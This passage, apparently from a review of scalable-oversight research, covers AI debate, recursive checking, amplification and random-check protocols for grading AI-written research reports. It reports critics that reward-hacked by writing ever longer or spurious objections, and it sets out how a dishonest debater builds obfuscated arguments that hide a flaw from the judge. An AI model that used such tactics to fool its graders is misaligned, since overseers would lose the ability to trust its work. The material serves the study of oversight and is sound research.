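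*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to that comparison. It added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and image-based reasoning, and used weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser's side was assigned at random. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) notes that on tasks with no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer without help. In the same talk, Michael called these results on tests of general and scientific knowledge "a little bit disappointing".

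Carro and colleagues' own experiment is more like judging a report. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether mirror life raises safety concerns. The experiment used no hidden text. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, while with a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the percentages imply only about 92 judges, and a group that size could score 57.6% by guessing. The gap between the two final figures could also be chance. Debate therefore seems to have corrected some false beliefs without making people reliable. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), who also studied judges with prior beliefs, likewise conclude in *AI Debate Aids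 Assessment of Controversial Claims* that debate is promising for contested claims.

AI judges gained less. Carro and colleagues tested eight models without assigning them any beliefs in their instructions, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics only when the judge was above some threshold of ability. In an earlier version of their post, they reported that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that removing the rebuttals made almost no difference. Before using debate to produce rewards, they recommend checking that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge responds to a criticism by checking it instead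 of taking the critic's word for it. For a developer grading reports, this is an argument for starting with a single critic, which costs less to run than a debate.

### Training with debate

Most of these experiments used models with no debate training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate copies of themselves. AI judges answered questions about long texts more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Training a single model to persuade the judge, with no opponent, did not produce a similar gain.

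*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports the strongest result so far. The team trained a model to solve hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge never saw the right answers. In one version, it read only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share $r$ of votes that favoured the solution, and the critic's was $1 - r$.

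| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the right answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps with a critic. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, as in the rubric experiments in the previous section. The stability seen with a critic would be valuable for research reports, because the reward alone doesn't show when to stop training.

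In early runs, the critic also learned to cheat by writing longer and longer criticisms, and it won on almost every problem whether or not the solution was right. Limiting its criticisms to 150 words fixed this but cut off explanations that might have helped the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that fooling the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without such limits. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and others in which solutions improved but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

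A mathematics problem has a single answer and can be checked using only what is on the page, but a critic of a report would have to find sources, and a judge would have to open them. None of these experiments trained a model to write long reports.

### Objections and replies

An opponent could win with a persuasive falsehood, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a claim the judge already believes is especially hard to dislodge. They suggest a majority vote of several judges, and Carro and colleagues' results give this some support. Combining the verdicts of several people who had each read the debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question first did not improve accuracy further. Requiring evidence that the judge can open probably helps more than adding judges, since the advantage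 of truth in Khan and colleagues' debates depended on real quotations.

Some critics of debate are alarmed by the idea of training models to persuade people. Irving and colleagues reply that ordinary training can already teach a model to fool its grader, and that debate at least rewards a second model for pointing this out. This reply holds only while the judge can follow the second model's explanation. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and others compared four kinds of oversight and found that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but that all four became less successful as the stronger side improved.

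Shared mistakes are a harder problem, because neither model will dispute them. Researchers usually give both sides equal ability by using the same model for each, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did, but this also gives both sides the same blind spots. DeepFact's audited disputes had this weakness too. A developer could use models from different companies, or make the opponent search for sources independently. Carro and colleagues found that discussion helped a panel of seven different AI judges (58.3% to 64.3%) but didn't help seven copies of one model (50.9% to 48.1%). This result concerns judges, not debaters, but it also suggests that using different models helps.

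Other disputes depend on evidence that the judge can't see, such as a paywalled study or a company's private data. Irving and colleagues compare this to debating whether a coin landed heads when nobody will reveal the coin. The judge can then rule that the question is unresolved and reward a writer who said so in the report. To stop writers from calling every question unresolved, they would let the opponent win by showing that available evidence does settle it. Under this approach, a true claim based on interviews or unpublished figures may earn no credit.

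Finally, a debate can miss errors that neither side has a reason to point out. Suppose the Harland trial found fewer deaths among monitored patients, but the report says it found no effect. Correcting this would strengthen the report's recommendation, so an opponent of the recommendation won't mention it, and the writer may not know about the error. Opponents also skip minor errors when they have more serious ones to attack. A critic may also fail to explain a flaw that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at telling good answers from bad ones than at stating what was wrong, and they saw no sign that this gap closed in larger models.

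Rewarding a critic for any error it can prove, whichever side the error favours, would expose some that would otherwise go undisputed. To look for the others, the grader still needs to check a few randomly chosen claims, including ones nobody has disputed.

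## Recursive checking of arguments

Recursive checking means judging the parts of a large piece of work, with AI help, and combining those judgments into a verdict on the whole. It is meant to cover the entire argument, whereas a debate follows only one path through it, so nobody checks the parts that neither side disputes.

Suppose a report recommends home monitors for heart failure patients over 70. The recommendation is the root of a tree, the arguments for it are the branches, and the claims that someone can check against a source are the leaves:

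- Health services should give monitors to heart failure patients over 70.
  - Monitors keep these patients out of hospital.
    - The Harland trial counted 338 admissions among monitored patients over 70 and 412 among the others.
    - The two groups were the same size.
  - The savings exceed the cost.
    - A monitor costs £240.
    - An admission costs £3,000.

The checker compares each leaf with its source, then works upwards, checking at every branch whether the statement would follow if everything below it were true. Here the second branch doesn't follow yet, because the tree omits how many monitors it took to prevent those 74 admissions. A checker who only verified each claim separately would miss this gap.

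Splitting an argument doesn't save work by itself. The previous section's argument with 343 facts also has 57 points where claims are combined, so a full check takes 400 judgements. To save effort, a developer has to either train models to make most of those judgements or check only part of the argument.

### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training method called iterated amplification. A person splits a question that is too hard to answer alone into smaller ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly.

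At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only from questions that the person can answer unaided. Once it has learned those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions, which become the next training examples. For each example, the person splits only one question and combines one set of answers, however many levels of sub-questions a full breakdown would have. A second model learns to imitate the person, which further reduces the human work. Nobody has to read the whole source. If the question is about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, the person can look at small parts of it and give the model questions about even smaller parts.

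The experiments used five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A program split the questions in place of a person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the right answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example splits instead of tens of millions of right answers. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the experiments didn't test whether people can split interesting real-world questions.

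In 2018, Leike and others proposed a related method called recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help a person evaluate work. For a research report, one assistant might compare quotations with their sources while another searches for missing trials. The person would read the assistants' findings and grade the report, and those grades would train the reward model. Each assistant would also have been trained on human grades, for a task small enough for people to judge.

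### Summarising books that the graders had not read

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried these ideas on a real task at OpenAI. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels, which averaged over 100,000 words in the training set:

1. A program cuts the book into chunks.
2. The model summarises each chunk, with summaries of earlier chunks as context.
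3. It joins those summaries in order, summarises groups of them, and repeats this until one summary is left.
4. People write summaries for single steps in this tree, or choose the better of two that the model wrote. Their choices train a reward model.

At each step, people judged a summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text was itself a set of summaries. Having someone read the whole book for each training example would have cost over 50 times as much.

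For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, though, and on average they were significantly worse than the human ones.

Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final text. Training on all levels of the tree worked no better than training on the first small part of it, and the last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before. Even changing where the program cut the text changed the summaries significantly. If a developer graded reports this way, some of the grade would probably depend on how the report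 was divided.

The tree does make mistakes easier to trace. If a single fact in the final summary looks wrong, someone can follow it down the tree to the passage it came from.

There is little evidence that later experiments have got much further. The debate experiments described earlier mostly concerned a single answer, and DeepRubric's trees of questions produce rubrics rather than verdicts. Geoffrey Irving, a co-inventor of debate, wrote in 2025 that follow-up experiments on overseeing stronger models had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments, the main problem with recursive methods.

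### How errors build up

If a conclusion needs 20 independent claims to be true and each is 95% likely, the chance that it holds is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

For the conclusion to be 95% likely, each claim would have to be 99.7% likely.

The 36% depends on the claims being independent. If the only possible error is one misread source that would make all 20 claims false together, the conclusion is 95% likely. If instead exactly one of the 20 is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each claim is still 95% likely but the conclusion is certainly wrong. A grader who looks at the claims one at a time can't tell these cases apart.

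Redundant evidence helps a lot when it is independent. Suppose three studies bear on each of the 20 claims, each study is right 95% of the time, and the report follows the majority. Each claim then has a 99.3% chance of being right, and the conclusion's chance rises from 36% to 86%. But three web pages that copied one press release provide no more evidence than one page. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, ask whether a person given three pieces of evidence can tell whether the pieces are independent. For research reports, checking this would often mean finding out where each source got its data.

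### When nobody reads the whole

Graders can miss some errors when they check each part separately. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that this is for a dance, but a model given only the passage wrote that it was "her hand in marriage". A higher-level summary that repeated this error would match its input, so the person grading it would have no reason to object.

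Wu and colleagues also worry about details that matter only in combination, such as small signs of growing resentment between two characters, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. Similarly, a literature review might cite 30 studies, and the manufacturer might have funded all 12 of the favourable ones. If each checker sees only one study and considers its funding a minor point, nobody will notice the pattern.

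Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran into similar trouble when they had people debate physics problems. They screened the judges for attention and critical reasoning, and accepted only those who had got at least one easy physics problem wrong. A dishonest debater could make statements that were each true but misleading together. So whenever an argument was split into statements, they added a question about which answer the statements really supported, and the debate could move to that question.

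Debaters also used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. If the debater is an AI, this can be remedied by saving a copy of it when it makes a statement and letting the opponent question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued. A human debater needs a teammate to stand in for the copy. A report has the same weakness if "admissions" means heart failure admissions in one branch and all admissions in another.

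### Obfuscated arguments

Another problem, which Barnes and Christiano could not fix, is that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal flaw that nobody can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false for other reasons, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Logic gives a simple recipe. Suppose statement F is false and a debater wants to defend it. The debater picks another statement, A, which as far as anyone knows is 50% likely to be true, and claims that

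1. A is true, and
2. if A is true, then F is true.

Together these would prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be wrong, but nobody can tell which without finding out whether A is true. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false, and a judge who checks 20 at random has about a 2% chance of finding the false one.

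Another example uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it has prime factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would defeat debate, because the honest side might convince the judge that a mistake in the test's proof would be much easier to find than a factor.

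Their physics debates worried them more. They believe someone could build a hard-to-spot obfuscated argument for every problem they studied, and they link to examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. One argument supported the wrong answer "It speeds up" with two subquestions, both answered "yes", and supported those answers with further subquestions. At the early splits it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than checking every step.

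Honest arguments could look much the same. Some had about 30 steps when less than half of the argument had been written out, and the largest disagreement over any basic claim was between 96% and about 100% confidence. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

Something similar could happen with a research report. Suppose a report says that monitors would save a health service £80 million a year, and gets this figure from a model with 200 inputs, each with its own source. An opponent points out that three comparable programmes saved nothing. One input mistakenly treats three years of admissions as a single year, but the opponent doesn't know this. If the grader checks 20 inputs at random, there is a 90% chance that all 20 will be correct. An honest report with a surprising result would look the same to the grader, because the opponent would still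 insist that there was a mistake and the checks would still find none.

This flaw can be found, but checking all 200 inputs at half an hour each would take 100 hours. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support an argument only if it is small enough that a search would find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. They think many important decisions need arguments that meet neither condition.

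Amplification has an equivalent problem, according to the discussion under their post. A person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer, and the resulting tree of questions can look just like one it can answer.

### Writing out every step

The doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoids obfuscation by not using recursion. The writer carries out the task and records every step. Where a step needs human judgement, the writer predicts what a person would say. The opponent then names one step that it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step.

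*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post explaining the method, gives the example of a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The review would include only randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks, measured final exam results and had no clear methodological flaws. Deciding which flaws are "clear" takes human judgement. If the search found 500 trials, the writer would record a predicted human verdict for each, the opponent would dispute one, and a person would judge only that one.

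Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that the number of human judgements needn't grow with the length of the task, and that the honest side needs only slightly more computing than the task takes. Both results also hold when human judgement varies, in which case the writer predicts how likely a person is to say yes. They also formalised one of the theorems in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

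The drawback is that the writer has to produce the full record. A research system can easily log its searches and its reasons for excluding studies, so this method suits a literature review with fixed rules. It works much less well for conclusions that rest on patterns the model learned in training. If a model reached an answer in 1,000 steps, and each took another 1,000 to explain to a person, the full record would have a million steps. Explaining only the one step that the opponent disputed would reduce the total to 2,000, but that is recursion again, and it fails if the opponent can't tell which step to dispute.

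The post suggests letting the opponent test the writer on a similar question to which the opponent secretly knows the answer, much like a known-answer claim. A writer that can't answer it probably couldn't support the original claim either. The method isn't general, though, because such tests are too hard to create for some kinds of question.

### Letting the opponent say "somewhere in here"

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to recursion and give the opponent an easier job. In the earlier recursive debates, the opponent had to find the false part. Here it only has to say how likely each part is:

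1. The writer, called the prover, states an answer. The opponent, called the estimator, gives the probability that the statement is true.
2. The prover splits the statement into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover chooses a subclaim to examine next, and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
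5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim. At each level, the prover gains points if the estimator's new probabilities conflict with its previous one in the direction that the prover predicted, and loses points if they conflict in the other direction.
6. At the last level, a person judges a single claim, and the score depends on how far the estimator's probability was from that verdict.

Consider the 20 claims of which exactly one is false. The estimator can give each a 95% chance and add that exactly one is false, which makes the conclusion false. The prover doesn't know which one it is either. If it picks a claim at random, says that 95% is too low, and a person then judges the claim, the prover gains 0.05 points when the claim is true and loses 0.95 when it is false. On average it gains

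$$0.95 \times 0.05 - 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0$$

The prover gains nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find. An honest prover is in a better position, because an estimator that calls a true conclusion unlikely must also give some subclaims too low a probability or contradict itself. The prover can then choose the subclaim where the error is largest.

The paper proves that an honest prover that can answer every subclaim correctly is guaranteed a minimum score whatever the estimator does, as long as the argument is stable in the sense explained below. It also proves that an estimator with computing power comparable to a dishonest prover's can keep that prover's average score low, even when the argument is unstable and obfuscated. The second result concerns averages over many questions, so it supports using the scores for training more than it supports trusting the verdict on a single report.

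"Comparable" also leaves out a large factor that depends on the number of subclaims. When a claim is split into $q$ subclaims, the bound on the estimator's computation grows with $q \times 2^{3q}$, so splitting into seven parts instead of two multiplies it by about 115,000. Each split therefore has to produce only a few subclaims.

The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and are now co-authors.

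### Stability in a literature review

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If no subclaim has more than a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

however the errors are related. A lower $\rho$ means a more stable argument.

The paper's example is a review of whether most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds do, a quarter of those findings would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so $\rho$ is 4. The next table applies the definition to a review of 60 studies, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. The last column assumes the errors fall in the most damaging way possible.

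| Conclusion | What the 60 studies report | $\rho$ | Highest chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most studies find the drug effective | 40 find it effective | 4 | 4% |
| Most studies find the drug effective | 31 find it effective | 31 | 31% |
| At most five studies found more strokes | None found more | 10 | 10% |
| No study found more strokes | None found more | 60 | 60% |

Ordinary reviews contain all of these. A comfortable majority is stable, while a narrow majority or a claim that something never happens is not. The protocol tends to reject an unstable argument even when its conclusion is true, so training with it would push a writer towards conclusions like the third one. That is often good practice, but a reader who needs to know whether any study found more strokes would get a weaker answer than the evidence allows.

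### Barnes's objection

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called the paper's title "a bit misleading". The original problem was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones that look the same. Anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but that also rejects many good ones. Barnes said the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be right. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020.

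Irving agreed and said the team hoped to see more debate experiments with people and to build more datasets for studying obfuscated arguments. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used poor tactics and could have made their arguments more stable by drawing on independent evidence. They mostly agree about what the protocol proves, but only experiments can show how often true conclusions have stable arguments. The July 2026 version of the paper keeps the title, says that the protocol "mitigates" the problem, and still lists practical training experiments as future work.

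Another commenter asked what happens if people are consistently biased, for example by rating any claim with a negative tone as improbable. Irving agreed that this can break the method, because every verdict in the tree ultimately rests on human judgements.

### One prover and a random check

Every kind of debate needs an opponent about as capable as the writer, and one of the two has to tell the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that a checker can sometimes manage without an opponent. In one of their methods, a single model, the prover, does the following:

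1. It lists every question about human judgement or outside data that its conclusion depends on, along with the answers.
2. It sends the checker a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it can't change an answer later without being caught.
3. It gives a short mathematical proof that it has a list matching the fingerprint, and that the conclusion follows from the answers on it.
4. The checker picks a few entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the checker compares them with the real data or asks a person.

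This works if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small share of the answers are wrong. To change the conclusion, a dishonest prover has to falsify more than that share, which random checks are likely to expose. If a conclusion can withstand errors in 5% of the answers, 59 random checks are enough for 95% confidence in it. The section on choosing claims uses the same calculation to measure the report's error rate. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making conclusions more robust by rewording a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

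In a second method, the outside data has a special algebraic structure, and the checker needs to look up only one value. Any database can be converted into that form, but ordinary web pages aren't already in it.

Both methods need an exact rule that leads from the answers to the conclusion. A statistical meta-analysis has one, because a program computes the result from the studies, but a recommendation argued in prose has one only if someone first writes down what evidence would justify it. The random check also can't reliably verify conclusions that depend on every answer. Earlier researchers proved that no single-prover method can work for all computations, because in the worst case the checker would have to verify every answer. For example, to confirm that none of 60 studies found more strokes, a grader using random checks would still have to open all 60.
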